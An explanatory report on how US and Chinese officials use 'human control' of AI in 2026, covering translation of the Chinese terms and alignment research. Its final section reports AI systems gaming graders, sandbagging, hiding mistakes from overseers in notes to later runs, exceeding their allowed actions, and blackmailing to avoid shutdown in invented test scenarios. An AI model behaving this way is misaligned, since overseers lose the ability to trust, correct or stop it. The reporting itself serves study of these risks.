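# What "human control" over AI means in US and Chinese diplomatic language

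## One phrase and three meanings

On 19 November 2026, Chinese President Xi Jinping told US President Donald Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should ensure that artificial intelligence (AI) "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

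Xi's sentence, as China's state news agency printed it, covers all AI, while Bessent described a promise about armed forces. A government could fully keep that promise, with an officer approving each strike, while a civilian AI system escaped its developers' control. A government could also satisfy one reading of Xi's sentence by licensing every chatbot in the country, yet have no rule about missiles. Xi had pressed the same point in Washington two months earlier, while Trump resisted curbs on the technology. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) put that contrast in its headline.

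### The technology

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of data how to produce a result, such as the next word of a reply or the label on a photograph. Its developers choose the data and the training method rather than writing its rules line by line. Training adjusts a huge number of internal values until the results look right, and the developers can seldom say exactly which values produce which behaviour.

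An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card, so that it can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It can send an email itself, for example, whereas a model that only answers questions leaves that to the user.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it covers change every few months. These models worry governments most. In May 2026, the news agency AFP reported in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, that the American company Anthropic had withheld one of them, Mythos, from public release to keep hackers from exploiting it.

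Alignment is the match between an AI system's behaviour and what its developers and users intend. A misaligned system pursues something else, and may do so very competently. For example, a developer might train an agent to write programs that pass a set of tests, and the agent might learn to rewrite the tests. This involves no malfunction or misuse, because the training rewarded passing. The harm in a test file is small, but an agent that manages money or a power grid could do far more damage in the same way. The extreme case is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily regain control.

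Since September 2026, the Trump administration has called AI in general "super intelligence" (SI), because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Researchers had long used "superintelligence" only for AI that far surpasses people at almost every task. Bessent uses SI in the administration's broader sense.

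### The three meanings

Control of the system means that an AI system does what its developers and users intend, and that people can correct it or shut it down. Alignment falls under this meaning. For example, a user who asks an agent to delete old newsletters from a mailbox has control in this sense if the agent deletes the newsletters, leaves the bank's letters alone and stops on command. An agent might do the job perfectly and still ignore the command to stop, and nobody would notice the defect until someone needed to stop the agent.

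Control of the decision means that a person, not a machine, decides on an action. For example, a bank's software may recommend refusing a loan, but an employee has to sign the refusal before it takes effect. Engineers call this arrangement a human in the loop, because the machine cannot act until a person approves. In diplomacy, the action at issue is mainly the use of force. How much control the person has depends on whether they have the time, information and authority to say no.

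State control means that a government decides which AI products, uses and content to allow, and supervises the companies that make the products. For example, a regulator might have a companion chatbot removed from an app store because it judged the chatbot unfit for children. The regulator can do this without knowing how the chatbot works or whether it does what its makers intended.

Any one of the three can hold while another fails. A drone that picks its own targets as its commander wished and flies home when recalled satisfies control of the system but not control of the decision. The bank employee may sign every refusal based on a summary skewed by a misaligned program, so that a person makes the decision but the program still determines the outcome. A ministry may license every chatbot on the market while neither its inspectors nor the companies know how those models behave when they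 run as agents.

When officials speak of human control, the possible meanings differ in who holds the control, what it covers, what failure it is meant to prevent, and how anyone could verify it.

| | Control of the system | Control of the decision | Control by the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds it? | Developers and users | A commander or another person with authority over the action | A government and its regulators |
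| Over what? | The behaviour of an AI system, including the power to correct it or shut it down | One action, above all the use of force | Products, uses and content, and the companies behind them |
| Against which failure? | Misalignment and, at worst, loss of control | A machine takes a grave step that no person chose | Companies or users do with AI what the government forbids |
| How could anyone check? | Tests before release and monitoring afterwards | Inspection of military procedures and records | Published laws, licences and penalties |

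Control by the state is the easiest to check from outside, since companies can hardly obey rules that they have not seen. Control of the decision leaves much less evidence. Jake Sullivan, then President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that arms control concerns how many weapons a state has and where it deploys them, while nuclear risk reduction covers practices for avoiding mistakes and miscalculation. Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot show whether an officer or a program gave an order, and a state could remove the officer's step with a change of software. The undertaking that Bessent announced is hard to verify for the same reasons. Eight days after his remark, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained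 how it would work.

Control of the system is hard to check, even for the company that built it, because a model may behave well in tests and differently in use. A foreign government, with no access to the model, would have to rely on what the company or the company's own government chose to disclose.

Official wording most often leaves open the third question, about the failure. At their Washington summit in September 2026, the two governments agreed on a communication channel for AI "incidents". An incident might be an agent escaping its developer's control, a weapon firing without an order, or a criminal group getting hold of a powerful model. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. The CBS News headline *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*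 (2026) includes the word "safety", which neither government used in its sentence on the channel.

None of the three meanings belongs to only one government. In 2023 the White House wrote of "the risks of advanced AI systems", which comes nearest to control of the system. In May 2026 Bessent wanted a "protocol" to keep "non-state actors" from getting hold of AI models, as AFP reported in The Standard. Under that approach the government decides who may have the technology, which is close to control by the state. Xi's sentence in Shenzhen directly followed a call to guard against the safety risks of AI, so he may well have had the behaviour of AI systems in mind. Both governments adopted control of the decision in 2024, for nuclear weapons.

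### How a meeting becomes a text

Leaders meet in private, and outsiders learn what they agreed from what the two governments choose to publish. Officials often settle the delicate points in advance. Berkowitz reported that Bessent worked on the incident channel with Chinese officials the weekend before the Washington summit. The outcome of a meeting takes one of five forms, which commit the two sides to very different degrees.

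A joint statement is a single text that both governments agree on and issue together. It commits them most because neither can later disown any of it, which also makes it hard to get. Biden and Xi issued none after their 2023 summit at Woodside, California, as Good Morning America noted. Joint statements can last for decades. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) still cited "the three Joint Communiques", which Washington and Beijing issued between 1972 and 1982, among the foundations of American policy on Taiwan. Those communiqués also set the terms on which the two countries opened diplomatic relations, so a joint statement on AI would not necessarily last as long.

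Sometimes the two sides agree on wording and each publishes it separately. After the Washington summit, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI". The White House used the same words with "SI" in place of "AI". The match is good evidence of a negotiated text, but the two versions still differ in small ways. The Chinese list put the next exchange "in" November 2026, and the American list put it "by" November. Wording of this kind commits both governments only where the two versions match.

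A readout is one government's own account of a meeting, which the other side need not have approved. Readers watch the subject of each sentence. "The two leaders affirmed" reports a shared position, while "President Biden emphasized" reports only Biden's. The Chinese account of Shenzhen follows the same convention. Xinhua wrote that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for the relationship, but attributed the sentence about human control to Xi alone. On that evidence, Xi was making a request, and Xinhua recorded no reply from Trump. Governments also leave it to the other side to report what its leader said. Asked about Xi's part in the 2024 conversation, Sullivan told reporters, "I'll leave that to the Chinese side to do."

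Two readouts of the same meeting can therefore differ considerably. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), on the Woodside meeting, reports that the leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through government talks. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) announces the talks without giving a reason for them. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, likewise judged the Chinese statement on AI to be vaguer.

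A fact sheet lists the results a government wants to advertise, largely to readers at home. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), on the Beijing summit in May, describes the deals in its full title as delivering "for American Workers, Farmers, and Industry". A fact sheet commits its publisher about as much as a readout does, and the other government hardly at all. The White House's September fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), reported that the two countries had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's list of outcomes contains no such item and continues to use "AI".

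An official's remark to the press comes last, and a colleague can correct it the next morning. It may still be the first news of a real development. Bessent spoke about talks on AI during the Beijing summit in May, and a few days later the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed them in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo confirmed only the dialogue and did not address Bessent's "protocol" or the non-state actors. The November agreement on military decisions also became public through such a remark, and Xinhua did not mention the agreement in its account of the Shenzhen meeting.

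None of the five is a treaty, though a text's title does not settle whether it is legally binding. In 1978 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' highest court, held that a joint communiqué could be a binding agreement, depending on its terms and circumstances. It found that the communiqué in that case, issued by the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey, did not commit the two countries to bring their dispute to court. A sentence that affirms "the need" for human control but sets no duty, deadline or procedure would be unlikely to count as a binding agreement.

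That leaves political commitment, which can be short-lived. When a reporter asked Sullivan in November 2024 whether the Biden administration had any assurance that Trump would carry out the new understanding on AI and nuclear weapons, Sullivan answered, "No, obviously not," and said the incoming administration would make its own decisions. He still expected much of the work to carry over on its own, since "everything doesn't get thrown out". By May 2026, little further cooperation had followed, according to an AFP report in The Standard.

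### The meetings, 2023 to 2026

- 15 November 2023, Woodside: Biden and Xi agree to open talks between their governments on AI.
- May 2024, Geneva: envoys hold the first of those talks and publish separate summaries, as Newsday reported.
- 16 November 2024, Lima: Biden and Xi affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- May 2026, Beijing: Trump and Xi agree to hold a dialogue between governments on AI.
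- 23 to 25 September 2026, Washington: Trump and Xi establish the dialogue and agree on a channel for AI incidents.
- 19 November 2026, Shenzhen: Xi asks that AI always remain under human control; Bessent afterwards reports an agreement on military decisions.

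## The Chinese and English words for control

In Chinese reports of the 2026 summits, Xi used two different words for human control of AI, both of which can be translated as "control". In September, Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (李 and 颜, 2026) reported that he called for preserving humanity's *guankong* (管控) of AI technology. In November, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026) reported that he asked that AI stay under human *kongzhi* (控制). The English accounts do not show this difference. The Business Times quoted "under human control" after the White House talks in September, and Xinhua's English account of the Shenzhen meeting has the same words. The Business Times first published its article on the morning of the talks, so its quotation may come from an interpreter.

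### The Chinese words

*Kongzhi* (控制) is the ordinary Chinese word for "control". Its first syllable, *kong*, once meant drawing a bow or reining in a horse, and *zhi* means to restrain. In Shenzhen, Xi used the word in the phrase 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下, "ensure that AI is always under human control". CCTV News' *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) quotes the Chinese wording of the 2024 Lima understanding on nuclear weapons, which uses the same word for human control of the decision to use them. The word can therefore refer to control of either a system or a decision.

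*Guankong* adds *guan* (管), to manage or be in charge of. Officials use the word for traffic, epidemics and border disputes. Xi's September phrase was 保持人类对人工智能技术的管控, roughly "maintain human management and control of AI technology", which came straight after a call to prevent the misuse of AI. Misuse is a concern for regulators, so the September wording leans towards control by the state, but only slightly. The phrase still puts humanity in control, and CCTV's commentators also wrote that nuclear weapons without *guankong* would threaten human survival. In Shenzhen, Xi used the word only for disagreements that the two countries cannot settle for now, where an English speaker would say "manage".

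*Kekong* (可控) puts *ke* (可), "can be", in front of *kong*. It describes the thing under control and leaves out who controls it. In June 2019 the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee, a government-appointed group of experts, included the phrase 确保人工智能安全可靠可控 in its eight principles, the *新一代人工智能治理原则*. Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019) translates the phrase as "ensure the safety, reliability and controllability of AI". Either an off switch or a licensing office could make a model *kekong*. In September 2026 Xi also wanted the two countries' differences to be *kekong*, meaning kept within bounds.

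Adding *zizhu* (自主), "being one's own master", before *kekong* changes the meaning. Officials use *zizhu kekong* (自主可控) to mean home-grown and free of foreign dependence. A chip is *zizhu kekong* if no foreign government can cut off the supply. A reader who knows only the parts of the phrase might take "autonomous and controllable" for a description of a well-behaved AI agent. In April 2025 Xi told the Communist Party's Politburo to build *zizhu kekong* AI hardware and software (自主可控的人工智能基础软硬件系统, abridged). The phrase also appears alongside work on AI ethics. *我国人工智能伦理监管需求分析及对策研究* (刘, 杨 and 高, 2021) argued for extending the ethical regulation of AI in stages, and was published in a journal series on AI's *anquan* and *zizhu kekong* development.

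*Shikong* (失控), from *shi* (失), "to lose", means "out of control" and can describe situations as well as machines. CCTV News used it when translating a CNN reporter's account of a near miss at sea. An American analyst's chatbot had misidentified a merchant ship's cargo, and US forces were preparing to board when an officer rechecked the report. In CCTV's translation, the episode 可能引发事态失控, "could have made the situation spin out of control". The word referred to the situation, as people could still switch off the chatbot. China's AI safety framework uses the same word for AI systems themselves.

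*Anquan* (安全) causes the most trouble, though it does not contain *kong*. It means both safety, which concerns accidents, and security, which concerns enemies. In Shenzhen, Xi asked the two countries to guard against AI's *anquan* risks (防范人工智能安全风险). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) uses "safety". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) uses "safety" in the headline and "security risks" just below it.

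Chinese officials' English wording varies too. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) says AI should become "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable", while its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) gives the first of those aims as "safety". The Chinese noun is *anquanxing* (安全性) in both, so the English could wrongly suggest that Beijing had moved from security to safety in two years. The same ambiguity makes the call to guard against risks that came just before Xi's Shenzhen request weaker evidence of what he wanted controlled than the English suggests, since he may have had hackers in mind.

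### The English words

English words for control also vary in meaning, and "control" is the broadest. In the Lima understanding, it refers to human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". In "export controls", it refers to a system of government permits, for which Chinese has another term, *guanzhi* (管制). On the day Xi asked for human control of AI, Trump opposed global regulation that could control it, as EconoTimes put it. Trump was objecting to control by the state, so we can infer little from his remark about whether he wants AI systems that people can correct and shut down.

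"Command" refers to authority over people. The US military defines command and control as "the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander" over forces. The Pentagon uses "judgment" for weapons that select targets themselves. Its 2023 directive requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander who fires a missile that finds its own target has used judgment, even though nobody steers it.

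"Oversight" is weaker than "control", since an overseer watches and may step in. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked, referred to "appropriate human oversight" of AI output in health care.

In US-Chinese diplomacy, "guardrails" first referred to the relationship between the two countries. In November 2021 Biden told Xi that they needed "common-sense guardrails" to keep competition from turning into conflict. China's foreign minister at the time, Qin Gang, complained in March 2023 that the Americans really wanted China not to hit back. AI companies use the word for the filters that stop a chatbot from giving dangerous answers.

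In the Reuters report that AsiaOne carried, Bessent used none of these terms about military decisions and said only that humans should "always be involved". A week later, Udinmwen's article, also in English, put the remark in stronger terms, with "in charge" in its headline and "in the loop" in its summary. An officer who receives a copy of the target list is involved, one in the loop can block the strike, and one in charge chooses it.

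### The formula in Chinese documents

In 2019 the expert committee wanted AI to be *kekong* (controllable) but did not say who should control it. The same committee did so in its ethical norms of 25 September 2021, which contain, character for character, the sentence Xi used in Shenzhen. The sentence ends a clause headed "ensure controllability and trustworthiness" (确保可控可信). *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), from China's Ministry of Science and Technology, reproduces the norms.

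The words before it give ordinary people the right to refuse an AI service, leave an interaction at any time and "terminate AI system operations at any time", in the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021). The Chinese verb translated as "terminate", *zhongzhi* (中止), is closer to "suspend" or "break off". These rights support reading "control" as control of the system. The same clause also gives humans full power to make their own decisions, which touches on control of the decision, but as customers or citizens rather than officers. *Guankong* appears elsewhere in the norms, for risks and product quality. CSET's translators noted that the committee gave no means of enforcement and no penalties.

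The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 brought the formula to an international audience and made developers responsible for it. In the official English version, "R&D entities" should make AI more explainable and predictable and keep it under human control. Here "control" again means control of the AI system. The same paragraph also covers state control, beginning with tests by risk level and "tiered and category-based management". A separate paragraph on military AI calls only for a "prudent and responsible attitude", so the 2023 formula had little to do with who fires a weapon.

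The formula about AI staying under human control then dropped out of China's main international AI texts for a while. China (2025), a submission to a United Nations commission on science and technology, gives several of these documents in both languages. The Shanghai Declaration of July 2024 has no sentence about human control. It keeps the adjectives that had followed the formula in 2023 (auditable, open to supervision, traceable, trustworthy) but attaches them to a call to "strengthen regulation".

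The Global AI Governance Action Plan of 26 July 2025 has thirteen points and never mentions human control in either language. It uses only *kekong*, in the phrase "ensuring safety and controllability" (安全可控) among the principles and as "controllability" (可控性) in the preamble. The point on AI safety calls for more interpretable and transparent AI, but it deals mostly with risk assessment, tiered management, emergency response and a system for tracing AI services to prevent misuse. This emphasis favours control by the state. An independent translation, Sinocism (2025), has "safe, reliable, controllable, and fair" in the preamble, which agrees with the official English. A further plan on AI ethics, in July 2026, also relied on "categorized and tiered" risk prevention, according to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026).

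Xi's return to the old sentence in November 2026 was therefore a choice, at least by whoever drafted the readout. But the words that used to explain it were gone, including those about the right to switch off and explainable models. The subject had also changed from developers to "China and the United States".

### One sentence from 2023, in both languages

The sentence about developers in the 2023 initiative shows how translation affects the formula and the words around it. The Chinese wording comes from *全球人工智能治理倡议*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

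| Chinese | Close to word for word | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| 研发主体不断提高人工智能可解释性和可预测性 | R&D bodies continually raise AI's explainability and predictability | "R&D entities should improve the explainability and predictability of AI" |
| 提升数据真实性和准确性 | raise the truthfulness and accuracy of data | "increase data authenticity and accuracy" |
| 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 | ensure that AI is throughout under human control | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" |
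| 打造可审核、可监督、可追溯、可信赖的人工智能技术 | build AI technology that is auditable, open to supervision, traceable and trustworthy | "build trustworthy AI technologies that can be reviewed, monitored, and traced" |

The formula means almost the same thing in both languages. The English word "remains" suggests that people already control AI, and the Chinese is more neutral on that point, but the difference matters little.

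The last row matters more. *Jiandu* (监督) usually means supervision by a superior, an inspectorate or the public, whereas "monitored" suggests technical monitoring by an engineer. Someone who read only the English would take the whole sentence to be about control of the system and miss that the Chinese leaves room for an outside supervisor. The Chinese text alone doesn't show how technical the promise sounds abroad. It also has no equivalent of "should", though the drafters had introduced the whole list as proposals.

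The Chinese and English texts differ more elsewhere in the initiative. In the Chinese, whoever supplies AI to another country should obey its laws and accept its legal jurisdiction (接受他国法律管辖). The English omits the duty to accept jurisdiction. That duty would matter to an American company, and it is a plain form of state control. The initiative also makes "social security" a condition of AI development. The Chinese term, *shehui anquan* (社会安全), means public safety and order, not welfare benefits such as pensions.

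### How much the translation matters

Translators who specialise in Chinese technology policy sometimes use both "safe" and "secure" rather than choose between them. Stanford University's DigiChina translation of the 2019 *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* refers to AI that is "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable". The slash is accurate, but a diplomat could not easily read it aloud.

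Some Chinese scholars want the governments to discuss terminology directly. In May 2026, Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, listed "dialogue on terminology and risk frameworks" among the narrow projects she thought realistic, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. American and Chinese scientists set a precedent in arms control in 2008, when they published a joint glossary of about a thousand nuclear security terms.

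Definitions are also political. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, whom the newsletter quotes too, called for "shared guardrails" but said China would not accept being brought into risk frameworks that the United States alone had defined. She also warned against using "AI security" as an excuse to restrict open-source models and scientific exchange. A glossary that translated *anquan* only as "security" would add to that worry.

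There is a good case that the concern about translation is overdone. *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), by another group at Fudan University, describes a "convergence in technological understanding" between the two sides and does not raise translation. It cites a Wall Street Journal report that the governments were weighing three risks: frontier models failing or escaping control, autonomous weapons behaving in uncontrolled ways, and non-state actors mounting large attacks with open models. Officials who can draw up that list can tell which danger they are discussing without agreeing on the meaning of *kongzhi*. In the newsletter's summary, the Tsinghua scholar Sun Chenghao also wrote of "loss of control over AI agents" much as an American researcher would.

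The sceptics seem to be right about the formula itself. It is as vague in Chinese as in English, so better interpreting in Shenzhen could not have told Trump who was to control what. Translation causes problems in related words. The Shanghai Declaration uses *jianguan* (监管) in two consecutive sentences, and the official English version has "regulation" in one and "supervision" in the other. An English reader would take "regulation" to be a government's job and "supervision" to be a person's.

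## Human control as a property of the AI system

Human control of the system requires developers to align it and to have a way to correct or stop it. They struggle with both because they shape a model by rewarding its results, so they know how it behaved in training but have to infer how it will behave elsewhere.

### How training can miss its aim

Companies turn a language model into a capable agent largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, an automated grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a programming task, the grader may run a set of tests. The score is a proxy for what the developers want, and training reinforces any behaviour that raises it.

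In reward hacking, the score rewards the wrong thing, as with the agent that earns full marks by rewriting its tests. In other cases the score is sound, but the model learns a habit that only happened to coincide with the goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes two well-known examples of systems that looked correct on their training data. A game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead, because the coin had always been there. A program for detecting pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray.

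A model can also learn to satisfy graders as an end in itself. Højmark and colleagues call such a model a reward-seeker. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker and an aligned model give the same answers, so training cannot favour one over the other. They behave differently only when the grader is mistaken or absent, and a developer who is not monitoring the model then would be unlikely to notice.

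Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, looked for a way to distinguish a reward-seeking model from an aligned one. They changed what the model had learned about the world instead of stating the grader's preference in the instructions, because a capable model may recognise such a test and answer accordingly. They used a language model to write thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers in which OpenAI's grader rewards one style of programming and OpenAI's leadership insists on the opposite. They trained one copy of the model under study on these documents, and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped, then gave both copies the same programming tasks. A reward-seeking model would use the style it had learned that the grader rewards, while an aligned model would use the style it had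 learned that the leadership wants.

The team chose trivial styles, such as single or double quotation marks, so that neither option made the code better. It first tested the method on three models it had trained, one to please a grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time.

The next tests used snapshots of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, taken partway through its reinforcement learning and before any safety training. Across 14 programming evaluations, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the conflict in the documents was between other authorities, such as users and leadership, behaviour changed comparatively little between snapshots.

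Another task made the model choose between keeping a promise to be honest with a supervisor and breaking it to get the job done. The late snapshot broke its promise in 87% of about 300 attempts after reading about a grader that rewards finished work, and in 9% after reading about one that rewards honesty. For an early snapshot, the rates were 40% and 24%. The 9% is as worrying as the 87%, because an inspector who tested only the copy that had read about the second grader would have found a mostly honest model, although its honesty depended on what it had read.

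No company would release a snapshot like this, so the 87% does not estimate how often a finished product fails to do what it said it would. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the programming tasks they tested, and they cannot rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favoured one authority. The trend during training is the more robust finding. They expect it to continue, because companies keep scaling up reinforcement learning, which rewards satisfying the grader in almost every task.

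### Why approving each step is not enough

Suppose a company puts a human in the loop of its agent's work. An employee sees each request to upload a file or run a script, usually with an explanation that the agent wrote. Each request can be harmless even when the sequence serves a purpose that the employee would have refused.

Incidents at OpenAI suggest how this could happen. On 16 September 2026 the company released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing such behaviour, together with six reports on its own models. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes each one. In one incident, a model had worked out an answer by running code, but its instructions required a web citation, so it uploaded a file to cite. An employee checking requests would have seen an ordinary upload and then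 an answer with a source.

In another incident, agents used an internal software repository as a message board to post their progress and ask one another for help. One agent read that others had found a task impossible and took this as "significant evidence" that its own answer was incomplete. Because repositories are meant for storing files, a single post might not have looked odd.

The reports about concealment matter more, because an approver depends on the agent's account of what it is doing. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model "many" times left notes for its own later runs about hiding mistakes or misbehaviour, which make that account unreliable. One note included the instruction "Be transparent only if asked." During the training of an unreleased version of Astra, the next model, notes urging later runs to feel no obligation to be subservient to people appeared 27 times. The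 OpenAI researcher Marcus Williams considered this relatively infrequent but still a cause for concern.

Højmark and colleagues cite a similar case from Anthropic's documentation of its Mythos model. The model obtained the correct answers to a task without authorisation, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

People do catch some of this. OpenAI's staff could read the notes in logs of the models' reasoning. The British government's AI Security Institute tested seven models and found actions outside the test's scope in 10 of 122 runs, according to Scientific American. In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos targeted the maintainer of a software project, who rejected its code. But an employee approving the two-hundredth request of the day from the company's own agent has less reason to check carefully than a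 maintainer, who expects strangers to send bad code.

The logs also do not show everything. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of another model, Claude Opus 4.8, during training. Højmark and colleagues report that the monitor found signs that the model was taking a grader into account in about 5% of the sampled episodes, even where the task did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

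It remains unclear how common such behaviour is outside laboratories. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent went beyond its task and took steps to avoid detection. The catalogue includes only incidents that someone noticed and recorded, so nobody can calculate a rate from it.

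Some experts also think talk of rogue agents is overblown. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward told Scientific American that the agent had done what it was asked to do, by cheating. That is a fair description, and it fits misalignment well, because an agent that reaches its goal by a route its developers would have forbidden is misaligned even if it isn't rebelling.

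### Correcting and stopping a system

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models defines the risk of loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition appears in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which draws on engineering methods for analysing accidents. The word "reliably" sets a high standard, since an off switch that works only when the system is behaving well is of little use.

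Someone has to notice a problem before anyone can stop the system. In early September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers had pieced the deleted pages together from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, so a government relying on the company for information would have learned of it from the researchers instead.

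An AI model is easiest to stop while it runs only on its developer's computers. OpenAI paused the training of Astra for two weeks in 2026 and put a larger training run on hold while it added safeguards, according to a report by the journalist Alex Heath quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Heath that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". The pause delayed development, but no outside customers depended on the model, which was not yet a product.

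Stopping an agent gets harder once it has acted on other people's systems. Ending the program does not remove files it has uploaded to public websites. In another of the incidents OpenAI disclosed, agents uploaded files this way although their instructions limited them to local files. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numerical values learned in training, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and no company or government can recall every copy. People may also hesitate to use a working off switch because a hospital or a payment system now depends on the agent.

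A misaligned system might resist as well. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a set of case studies published by Anthropic, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe experiments from the year before in which models from several companies would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. The scenarios were invented, so they are poor evidence of how often a model would do this in a real workplace, but they show that a shutdown procedure should not depend on the model's cooperation.

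Correcting a model is harder than stopping it. Developers usually train against bad behaviour when they find it. Højmark and colleagues argue that with a reward-seeker, this may only change what the model has learned about where graders look. As preliminary support, they cite earlier work in which such training carried over markedly less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. Developers can also restore an earlier version of the model or take away its tools and passwords. These remedies work even if no one understands what went wrong, but they make the system less useful.

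### When misalignment becomes loss of control

None of this yet amounts to loss of control in the strict sense. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the latest edition of a scientific review with more than a hundred expert contributors, reserves the term for cases in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and people can regain it only at extreme cost or not at all. The 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". The newer wording also covers cases in which people know how to regain control but few could accept the consequences, such as those of switching off a country's payment system.

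Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for such an outcome. The system must be capable of undermining control, it must tend to use that capability, and people must have deployed it with enough access to do harm. In February 2026 they judged that capabilities were still well short of what loss of control would require. The Hugging Face break-in came five months later, so that judgement is now dated. Still, nothing in the published accounts of the incidents above suggests that people could no longer stop the systems.

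Experts disagree widely about how likely the severe cases are. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, finds them only weakly plausible but recommends that governments keep monitoring the abilities that would make them possible, because better measurement guards against both overreaction and neglect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats highly autonomous systems as a more pressing concern and also recommends tracking abilities such as self-replication and resistance to shutdown.

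The Singapore document also covers cases in which people gradually hand over control without any AI system trying to take it. Bengio and colleagues leave these cases out of their main discussion of loss of control. The term is even looser in Chinese. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) notes that the Chinese literature has no settled definition of *shikong* (loss of control) for AI.

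### China's safety framework

The clearest Chinese official text on this meaning is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of 15 September 2025. Two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued it: the standards committee TC260 and the national computer emergency centre. Universities, research laboratories and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei took part in the work. The framework is non-binding guidance.

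*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the framework's new appendix on the principles of trustworthy AI puts loss of human control at the top. The appendix calls for a "human control system" at critical stages, so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". The framework also proposes "circuit breakers and one-click control" to prevent loss of control in "extreme situations". A circuit breaker cuts a system off when it crosses a set limit, and one-click control presumably lets an operator step in at once.

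These passages concern how AI systems behave and how to stop them, so they belong under control of the system. The clause on final authority also comes close to control of the decision, though it is about AI in general and not specifically about weapons. The framework also uses "loss of control" for knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The danger there is that terrorists could get this knowledge through an AI system, which may be working exactly as its user intends. Counting mentions of the phrase would therefore overstate how much the framework has to do with misalignment.

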